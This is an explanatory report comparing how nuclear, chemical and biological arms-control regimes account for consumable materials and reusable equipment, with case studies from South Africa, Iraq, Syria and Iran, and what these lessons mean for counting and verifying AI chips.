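# Consumable materials and reusable equipment in arms-control accounting, and what the difference means for AI chips

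## What does it mean to control a technology by accounting for its inputs?

Input-based accounting checks whether states or companies are keeping an agreement about a dangerous product by tracking what goes into making it. Inspectors record these inputs and compare the records with what they find in mines, factories and stores, rather than searching for the product itself. Nuclear and chemical arms control both rely on this method. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check states' accounts of their nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the production, use and stockpiling of certain chemicals and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them. In recent years researchers have proposed similar accounts for AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models.

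One reason to count inputs is that the finished product can be hard to find. A nuclear warhead fits in a lorry, a state can hide it in any of thousands of buildings, and an inspector who finds it is too late to stop it being made. Production is usually harder to hide, because it takes large plants, specialised equipment and years of purchases and shipments.

A trained AI model is harder still to find, because it is a file. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that rules on the use of AI therefore cannot be enough. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen, so a regulator has little hope of finding every copy once someone has leaked or stolen the file. They add that the harm from a model need not grow with the number of its users, because one person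 who uses a model to design a new pathogen can send the design to anybody. They conclude that regulators must also watch the development of models, and that computing power is probably the most practical input to watch.

### From input to product

For a nuclear weapon the chain begins with uranium ore. A mill turns the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and after chemical conversion an enrichment plant spins the uranium in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium with a low share of it fuels power stations. With a high share it can go into a bomb. (A second route to the bomb runs through plutonium, which reactors produce.)

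To make a chemical weapon, a factory reacts precursor chemicals in a vessel to produce a toxic agent, and workers then fill shells or bombs with it. The reaction uses up the precursors, but workers can clean the vessel and use it to make something else.

The chain for an AI model has two parts. Chipmakers turn silicon and other materials into chips, and operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres. Meanwhile, a developer gathers data and designs a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers. During training, the chips repeatedly run the data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers a little each time to improve the network's output. The final numbers, called the model weights, are the trained model, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file. The developer or its customers then use the model, for example to answer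 questions or write code, in a stage called inference.

### The terms of an account

A consumable input is one that the process transforms, destroys or incorporates into the product, such as the precursor that becomes nerve agent. Reusable equipment, like a reaction vessel, a centrifuge or a chip, remains available after each use.

Accounting for both consumable materials and reusable equipment requires distinguishing stocks from flows. A stock is the amount held at a given moment, such as the tonnes of uranium in a store on 1 January. A flow is the amount made, moved or used over a period, such as the tonnes that left the store during the year. For a consumable input, stocks and flows are linked because whatever leaves the store must show up somewhere else or in the product. The IAEA's central calculation, the material balance, relies on this link.

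Inspectors have to test any declaration a state makes for correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that should be listed. Suppose a government declares one data centre with 10,000 chips. If inspectors count 10,000 chips there, the declaration is correct on that point, but it is incomplete if the government has another data centre it didn't declare. Completeness is harder to test because inspectors have to look in places nobody has told them about.

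Most of these inputs are also dual-use, meaning they have both lawful and forbidden uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is also a precursor of mustard gas. Banning such an input would also shut down the lawful industry that uses it, while accounting for the input lets that industry continue under monitoring.

### Chips, and the units for counting them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most current designs descend from graphics processors (GPUs). According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a server holds four to eight closely connected chips, a rack holds many servers, and a data centre holds many racks, which its operators can treat as a single computer. According to the same paper, a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power costs 35 to 60 billion dollars to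 build.

"Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and it has two units that are easy to confuse. FLOP counts arithmetic operations performed (the letters stand for floating-point operations). FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip can perform them. The relation between the two is

C = R × u × t

where C is the work done in FLOP, R the rated speed in FLOP/s, u the fraction of that speed which the chips actually reach, and t the time in seconds.

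American regulation once set reporting thresholds for both work done and capacity held. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required owners to report any cluster of chips in a single data centre that was capable of more than 10^20 operations a second and joined by fast enough connections. A state-of-the-art rack performs about 5 × 10^17 operations a second and draws 120 kilowatts, so about 200 racks drawing 24 megawatts would reach the capacity threshold. Those racks would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days at their full rated speed, or in about a month at 40 per cent of that speed. The owner could then use the same racks for another run.

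Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would provide the same computing power. A chip with twice the H100's arithmetic speed counts as two. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, so two sites with the same total may not be equally good at training a large model.

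Training and inference mostly run in the same kind of data centre. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer from the finished model, but models give so many answers that inference uses most AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. An inspector should therefore expect to find many chips doing ordinary commercial work, whatever else their owners may be doing.

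### Why compute became the thing to count

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Sastry and colleagues argue for singling out compute because of four properties: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Most later writers repeat this version of the argument.

Large-scale AI computing is detectable because of its physical size and power use. A machine with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling, and the buildings that house such machines can cover several football fields. The paper cites an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite picture of the roof does not show which computations run inside.

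Chips are excludable because they are physical. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and the capacity one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else. Access to ideas is harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed, and a published dataset or set of model weights is no easier to recall.

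Chips are quantifiable in that an inspector can count them and measure their speed, memory and connection bandwidth, whereas there is no comparable unit for a research team's talent.

The last of the four properties is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when the paper appeared. Anyone who wants to record chips as they are made therefore has few factories to visit. Politics can change this property more easily than the other three, and the paper warns that the concentration may not last.

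Their comparison of inputs and outputs rates compute "high" on all four counts and the trained model "low" on detectability and quantifiability. This difference is the basic argument for controlling inputs. The ratings are the authors' judgement, not measurements, but the ordering is hard to dispute.

A stronger doubt is whether dangerous models always need large amounts of compute. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a shorter statement of the argument by three of the same authors, concedes that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability. It also cites AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy. DeepMind trained it with fewer than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American reporting threshold for general models. An account of large clusters would miss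 a dangerous model of that size. The paper argues that the most capable models at any time will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. That is a fair defence of the method for the leading models, but small specialised ones would need other kinds of control.

By June 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board had taken up the argument in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the independent scientists' own view, not the UN's. The brief repeats the four properties and puts a fifth before them, that compute is necessary for frontier AI. Much of the 2024 paper concerns what a government can do with the companies and chips within its reach, whereas the board considers the harder task of how rival states could check one another's claims. The brief notes that excludability makes compute contested as well as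 controllable, because some countries already use export controls to deny chips to others. It also warns that developers could evade shipment tracking by renting computing capacity in another country.

Detectability, excludability and concentration all concern who has the chips and who can get them. Quantifiability covers both the capacity of the hardware and the compute that went into a particular model, a distinction Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a note. An inspector can establish the capacity by counting chips and reading their specifications, but still not know whether the chips were used over the past month to serve a chatbot or to train a forbidden model.

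An inspector accounting for a material must find out where it went. If all the uranium is still in the store, none of it has gone into a bomb. For a machine, the inspector must also find out what it was used for, because a chip can be in its declared rack on the day of every inspection and still have been used for forbidden work in between. How far material accounting can be applied to AI depends on whether anyone can find this out, and on how much secrecy and trust would be lost in doing so.

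### The state of international talks

As of late November 2026, no treaty limits how many AI chips a state may hold or what it may do with them. The existing restrictions are national, chiefly American export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) records. One state imposes such controls on another, and they give neither side a way to check what the other does with its chips.

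The AI talks between Washington and Beijing cover other matters. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers that term to AI), which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The official texts provide for exchanging views on risks and benefits and for a channel to communicate about incidents (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

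Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Wider talks have not produced limits either. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In Geneva on 21 November, states meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord on autonomous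 weapons, but did not commit to binding rules. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*). Those talks concern weapons that choose their own targets, and a treaty on them would not by itself require states to count chips.

Chip accounting between states is still a proposal. Practical experience with input-based accounting comes from agreements that cover other items, above all nuclear material.

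## How does accounting work when the input is used up?

A factory can dissolve uranium, press it into pellets or turn it into a gas, but outside a reactor the number of uranium atoms stays practically the same. Nuclear accounting depends on this. Inspectors can take the amount of material a plant held on 1 January, add what has come in since and subtract what has gone out to work out how much it should hold on 31 December. They can then measure what is there.

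### The material balance

The calculation is

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

where MUF stands for material unaccounted for. Opening inventory plus receipts minus shipments gives the book amount, the closing inventory is what the operator measures, and MUF is the difference. The safeguards glossary that the IAEA issued in 2022 words the middle terms more broadly, as all increases and all decreases, so that an operator can also enter material it has produced on site or measured and thrown away.

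Whether a MUF is suspicious depends on the form of the material. Reactor fuel assemblies are separate items that the IAEA tracks by serial number, and for such items it expects a MUF of exactly zero. Any other result means somebody has made a mistake or removed something. In plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF even if everybody is honest, because no scale or laboratory analysis is exact. MUF can even be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained material.

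The importance of missing material depends on how much a bomb needs. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For uranium below that level, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, because the material would first need further enrichment. The figures allow for unavoidable losses in manufacture.

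The IAEA also estimates that a state with tested facilities ready could turn plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but would need three to twelve months starting from low-enriched uranium. A yearly material balance could therefore reveal a loss long after the missing material had been made into bomb components.

### Why a large plant can lose a bomb's worth

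Suppose somebody removes 8 kg of plutonium over a year from each of two processing plants. Both plants measure every line of the material balance with a standard error of half a per cent, so about two thirds of their measurements fall within half a per cent of the true value. For simplicity, suppose also that this year's measurements happen to be exactly right.

| | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
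| Opening inventory | 20 kg | 1,600 kg |
| Receipts | 100 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Shipments | 95 kg | 7,600 kg |
| Closing inventory | 17 kg | 1,992 kg |
| MUF | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Standard error of MUF | 0.7 kg | 57 kg |

The last row combines the errors of the four lines above MUF. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the large plant, that is √(8² + 40² + 38² + 10²), or about 57 kg.

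Because the measurements may be inexact, the inspectors need a rule for when to investigate. Suppose they investigate any MUF so high that measurement error alone would produce it only one year in twenty. The alarm threshold is then 1.645 standard errors. At the small plant this is 1.2 kg, so the missing 8 kg are obvious. At the large plant it is 93 kg, and removing 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to just under 7. A thief would have to take about 186 kg, or 23 significant quantities, before the inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of noticing.

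Although these plants are hypothetical, their scale is realistic. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate roughly eight tonnes of plutonium a year. Better instruments help, but cutting the measurement error from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent would still leave the large plant with a standard error of 28 kg.

More frequent balances help only to a limited extent. In a monthly balance, the errors on receipts and shipments shrink to about 3 kg each because less material passes through, but the errors on the two inventories stay at about 8 kg each. The combined error is about 12 kg. This smaller error improves the odds of catching somebody who takes everything at once, but does little against what the IAEA calls protracted diversion, in which the thief takes a small fraction at a time (here less than 700 grams a month). Inspectors also can't assume that errors cancel out over the year,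 since a badly calibrated scale can be wrong in the same direction every day.

The IAEA calls hiding a theft inside the expected error "diversion into MUF". An operator could also overstate shipments, borrow material from another plant for the inspection, or replace real items with dummies. Inspectors therefore do not rely on the balance alone. They also use seals and cameras, as Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. If these indicate that nobody has touched a container since the last measurement, inspectors can reuse the old figure instead of measuring again, which adds no new error.

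### In what sense is uranium consumed?

Enrichment sorts uranium atoms into two streams, one with more uranium-235 than before and one with less, called the tails, so it does not use the uranium up. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 71 kg of uranium-235. If a plant makes uranium enriched to 90 per cent from them and leaves tails of 0.3 per cent, it gets about 46 kg of product and 9,954 kg of tails. The product contains 41 kg of uranium-235 and the tails contain 30 kg. Inspectors can therefore check two totals, one for all the uranium and one for uranium-235. The operator records a decrease in natural uranium and a matching increase in the categories for the product and the tails.

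The balance gives no direct count of the centrifuges that do the sorting. (Treaties have dealt with centrifuges in other ways, by limiting their number for example.)

A reactor uses up part of its uranium. Fission splits uranium-235 into lighter elements, while some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. The operator has to calculate and record how much uranium was lost and how much plutonium formed. The IAEA can end safeguards on material once it determines that the material has been consumed, diluted until it is unusable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or made practically impossible to recover.

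Building a bomb, by contrast, leaves the fissile material intact until the bomb is detonated. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years and uranium-235 one of 700 million, so the core of a warhead far outlasts the rest of it. A state can remove the core and reuse the metal. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme, and American power companies burned the result as fuel.

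"Consumable" is therefore an imprecise word for fissile material. The material is easy to account for because it can only be in one place at a time, even inside a bomb.

### South Africa's missing years

The balance needs an opening inventory, and inspectors who arrive after production has begun must accept the state's figure or reconstruct it. South Africa closed its pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba in 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave its first inventory to the IAEA that October. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, and had taken them apart before joining the treaty. The inspectors had to establish whether the declared stock of highly enriched uranium was all the plant had ever made.

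They worked backwards from the plant's operating records and the uranium that remained. The natural uranium fed in had to match the enriched uranium and tails that came out, both in total and in uranium-235. The plant's history made this difficult. In August 1979, for example, an unwanted reaction between the uranium gas and the hydrogen that carried it shut the plant down for months.

The isotope sum did not balance at first. A small error in the figure for the uranium-235 left in the waste can cause such a discrepancy. If the average tails in the example above had been 0.25 per cent instead of 0.3, the same ten tonnes of natural uranium would have yielded 51 kg of product instead of 46. For a hundred tonnes, the discrepancy would be about 55 kg of product containing 50 kg of uranium-235, which is two significant quantities.

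After further work on the records, the IAEA told its General Conference in September 1993 that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. The quantities remained confidential, as safeguards inventories normally do. The finding did not establish that the two amounts were equal, and it depended on a government that had given up its weapons and opened its records. But the inspectors could reconstruct more than a decade of production because every kilogram of enriched uranium had left behind a larger quantity of depleted uranium, which they could still measure.

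### How the Chemical Weapons Convention counts precursors

Chemical reactions destroy the molecules that go into them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's definitions reflect this. "Production" of a chemical is its formation through a reaction, and "consumption" is its conversion into another chemical. "Processing" covers physical steps, such as mixing or purifying, that do not change the molecule. A factory that mixes thiodiglycol into ink as a solvent processes it, while one that turns it into mustard gas consumes it.

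The Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much lawful industry depends on them.

| | What it lists | When a site must declare | What the site reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents with hardly any lawful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and precursors one step away from them | Any production, except under 100 g a year in laboratories for research, medicine or pharmacy | Amounts made, consumed, received, shipped and stored, and the scheduled precursors used |
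| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with some lawful use, such as thiodiglycol | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical (1 tonne for precursors) | Amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | Above 30 tonnes produced a year | Production, within a broad range |

For Schedule 1 the Convention also sets a ceiling. No state may hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year, and it may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The ceiling thus applies to the stock and to the flow. Without the limit on flow, a state could make a tonne, use it and make another as often as it liked. (The Convention also restricts some of the equipment, including the size of reaction vessels.)

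Reports are less exact for chemicals with more lawful use. A Schedule 1 facility reports every term that a material balance needs. A Schedule 2 site reports its flows but not the stock in its tanks, so inspectors need the site's own records to close a balance. A Schedule 3 site need only report a range, for example that it produced between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, which is too wide to reveal a missing tonne. This spares ordinary chemical companies a great deal of paperwork, but inspectors know least about the chemicals that exist in the largest quantities.

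The proportions of a chemical reaction limit how much of a weapon can be made from a given amount of precursor. One molecule of thiodiglycol can become at most one molecule of mustard gas. Their molecular masses are 122 and 159, so a tonne of thiodiglycol yields no more than 159 / 122 = 1.3 tonnes of mustard gas.

Suppose an ink factory buys 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year and has none left at the end. If inspectors analyse the ink and find that the year's output can contain only 46 tonnes, the other 4 tonnes could have become up to 5.2 tonnes of mustard agent. The true amount would be lower, since no factory achieves a perfect yield and some of the liquid may have leaked. But the inspectors now have an upper limit on how much mustard agent could have been made, and they can ask the factory to account for the missing 4 tonnes.

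By the same arithmetic, a site that consumes just under a tonne of thiodiglycol a year, which it need not declare, could make almost 1.3 tonnes of mustard. Routine inspections of such sites begin only above 10 tonnes a year, enough for 13 tonnes of mustard. Mustard can also be made without thiodiglycol, and a thiodiglycol balance would not reveal that production.

The conserved quantity is the number of atoms for uranium and the ratio of precursor to agent for thiodiglycol. In both cases, something measurable ends up in the product or remains as a physical trace, and inspectors can compare it with the state's declaration. The method still works when the ratio is only approximate, but inspectors can conclude less from it. No such ratio links the computations a chip performs to anything the chip loses.

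### Iraq's growth medium

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and demands no accounts. But after the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Iraq denied having made any.

A state needs growth medium, a mixture of nutrients, to grow bacteria in quantity. Hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. UNSCOM gathered information on Iraq's foreign purchases and reported to the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of medium in 1988. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the imports would have lasted nearly two centuries. Much of the medium had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kg, far larger than the packages that hospital laboratories normally buy.

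Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of growth medium. Its officials said they had sent medium to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it there in 1991. UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the medium for biological weapons and had used part of it to make them.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted it had produced biological agents. In August, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, it admitted it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with them. UNSCOM's October 1995 report gives the quantities Iraq now declared, including 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax.

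The amount of anthrax that can be grown from a given quantity of growth medium depends on the strain, the recipe and the skill of the staff, so there is no exact ratio between the two. UNSCOM did not need one, because the gap between the 39 tonnes purchased and the 200 kg hospitals used each year was too large for any reasonable assumption about hospital use to explain. A smaller purchase, or one by a country with a large vaccine industry, would have been much harder to judge.

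The method did less well later in the same case. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who then led the UN inspections, told the Security Council that Iraq's latest declaration had left out some 650 kg of imported medium, enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The United States and Britain treated gaps of this kind as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in March. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no stocks of biological weapons. It judged in 2004 that Iraq had apparently destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992.

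The unexplained growth medium was good evidence that Iraq had once run a secret programme, but poor evidence that it still had weapons twelve years later, because a state that destroys its stocks without keeping records leaves the same discrepancy in its accounts as one that hides them. An inspector who finds a discrepancy has grounds to ask questions and visit more places, but cannot tell from the figure alone where the material went.

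### Syria's false declaration

Inspectors use a material balance to check whether a state's declarations are correct. It helps them much less in checking whether the declarations are complete, since a secret plant can have its own supply of material and its own books. Baker finds that nuclear safeguards before the 1990s repeatedly missed undeclared facilities for this reason, and that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. Baker knows of no major safeguards failure in countries where the protocol applies.

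False declarations can still be useful, because a state that lies in detail has more chances to contradict itself. Baker gives an example from Syria's nuclear programme. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. The IAEA later judged that the building had very likely been a secret reactor.

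Even so, a government can maintain a false declaration for years, as Syria did with its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, soon after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, a district outside Damascus. It declared a stockpile, and the declared weapons went abroad for destruction under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the Convention. The OPCW then spent eleven years asking about gaps and contradictions in the declaration.

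In December 2024, when President Bashar al-Assad fell, OPCW (2024) still counted 19 unresolved issues. They concerned significant amounts of chemical weapons that Syria might never have declared, and others that it had declared but whose fate inspectors could not verify. The inspectors had known for a decade that the account was inconsistent, but under Assad they never obtained the access or documents to find out why.

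The breakthrough came when a new government let inspectors in and gave them papers from the old programme. By January 2026 the OPCW had information that more than 100 sites might have been involved, beyond the 26 Syria had declared, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May a team found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. France told the Security Council that the find was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme.

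Syria amended its declaration in June, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in the country since 2014 (Arab News, *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*). The Turkish report *BM* quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the inventories at the sites the OPCW visited matched Syria's latest declarations.

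Syria's account remains open. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Convention's members on 24 November 2026 that a team had identified further items at the start of the month. They were probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, and this time included no chemicals or bombs.

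## How have treaties counted equipment that lasts?

Uranium accounting tracks where a plant's material has gone, but it doesn't measure how much the plant could enrich next year. That depends on the plant's centrifuges, which lose no measurable material as they enrich uranium. Negotiators who wanted to limit enrichment in Iran therefore counted the centrifuges, as earlier treaties had counted missiles and tanks.

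### How much work a centrifuge does

A gas centrifuge is a thin cylinder that spins very fast. The operator feeds it uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the gaseous form of uranium. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many in a cascade, where each stage enriches it a bit further.

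The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting the machines have done. It depends on the amount of uranium and on how far apart the machines have driven the two streams:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. V is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and grows as the mixture gets closer to being purely one or the other.

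The IAEA's significant quantity of uranium-235 is 25 kg, about the amount in 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. A plant that starts from natural uranium (0.711 per cent uranium-235) and leaves tails of 0.3 per cent uses 218.2 kg of feed and produces 217.2 kg of tails for each kilogram of product. Enriching that kilogram takes 1.76 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 separative work units (SWU). The 28 kg takes about 5,400 SWU and 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium.

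How long that takes depends on the machines. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that 5,060 of Iran's first-generation IR-1 centrifuges could make 1,400 to 2,000 kg of UF6 enriched to 3.5 per cent in a year. If the tails are 0.4 per cent, that is 3,400 to 4,900 SWU a year, or 0.7 to 1 SWU per machine. At that rate, the 5,060 machines would need 13 to 19 months to make the 28 kg.

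They would need much less time if they started from uranium that was already partly enriched:

| Enriched uranium at the start | Work needed for 28 kg at 90% | Time for 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,400 SWU | 13–19 months |
| 300 kg of UF6 at 3.67% | 4,460 SWU | 11–16 months |
| 1,100 kg of UF6 at 3.67% | 1,930 SWU | 5–7 months |
| 73 kg of UF6 at 60% | 63 SWU | 5–7 days |

(The last row assumes tails of 20 per cent, since an operator with such rich feed can afford to waste some. The times leave out rearranging the cascades and turning the gas into metal.)

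Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations, takes almost two thirds of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. A limit on centrifuges alone would therefore fail if the state could stockpile low-enriched uranium. A limit on the stockpile alone would also fail, because with the roughly 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges that Iran had at its main plant before 2015, the time in the second row would shrink to four or five months.

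### The machine account in the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union that limited both its centrifuges and its enriched uranium. *Annex I*, the deal's technical text published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), allowed Iran to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years, all at Natanz. For fifteen years Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of UF6 enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, and it had to dilute any surplus or sell it abroad. These limits correspond to the second row of the table.

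The Iran nuclear deal capped the number of centrifuges rather than their enrichment capacity, so it also had to specify their type, because newer Iranian models do several times the work of an IR-1. Iran could test the newer models only in small numbers, such as a single IR-5 or a cascade of up to ten IR-4s, and its research could not add to the stock of enriched uranium. For the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, Iran had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams through welded pipes that left nowhere to draw off either one.

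Under the nuclear deal, Iran could store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, it moved about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2ms into storage at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them. Centrifuges last for years but do break down, so the deal needed a rule for replacements. Iran could take a machine out of storage only to replace a failed one of the same type, and only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. If the stock of spare IR-1s fell to 500, Iran could start making them again, but no faster than the machines were breaking, and it could not hold more than 500 spares.

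None of this would have revealed a centrifuge that Iran built in secret and installed somewhere else. So the monitoring also covered two parts that are hard to make: the rotor tubes that spin inside a centrifuge and the bellows that join them. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows in the country, including those already inside centrifuges, and inspectors could count and number them. Iran also had to declare the machines that shaped these parts, which the IAEA could monitor continuously. If the inventory was complete, every new centrifuge would contain parts the inspectors already knew about. The rotor monitoring was to last twenty years, twice as long as the cap on centrifuges.

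Where the parties wanted equipment permanently out of use, they agreed on how to disable it. Iran had to remove the core vessel from the unfinished reactor at Arak and fill the vessel's openings with concrete. In one test cascade at Natanz, it had to remove the rotors and inject epoxy resin into the pipes.

### What the IAEA can no longer reconstruct

President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one, and in February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether. Some cameras stayed in place. When inspectors saw the four cameras from a centrifuge workshop in September 2021, one had been wrecked and its recording unit and storage medium were missing, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal.

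The IAEA had by then lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that lets them trust an earlier count. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it said it would not be able to restore this knowledge for the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows. Inspectors still had access to the declared enrichment plants until June 2025, and just before that month's war the plants contained 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges. The IAEA could count those but could not determine how many more Iran had made since 2021 and put elsewhere, so its count might be correct but incomplete.

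When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA also lost continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium. It called for urgent action on that gap but did not call it permanent, probably because inspectors who regain access can measure the surviving uranium and tails and compare them with earlier records, as they did in South Africa. By contrast, a centrifuge built in 2022 did not reduce any stock they had measured. They could estimate only a rough upper limit on the number of centrifuges from purchases of aluminium or carbon fibre. Materials do not always have this advantage. The IAEA's list of things it can no longer reconstruct also includes heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, because no independent party measured how much Iran produced in those years.

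A few missing centrifuges matter more when the uranium stock is larger. The IAEA estimated that on the eve of the war Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which further enrichment could turn into nine lots of 28 kg at 90 per cent. A hidden hall with 500 IR-1s, the number of spares the deal let Iran maintain, could make the first lot in seven to ten weeks. With only the 300 kg of low-enriched gas that the deal allowed, the same 500 machines would have needed nine to thirteen years. Such a hall would not have to be large. According to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, the rotor assembly of an IR-1 is about 180 cm long and each rotor is 10.5 cm across.

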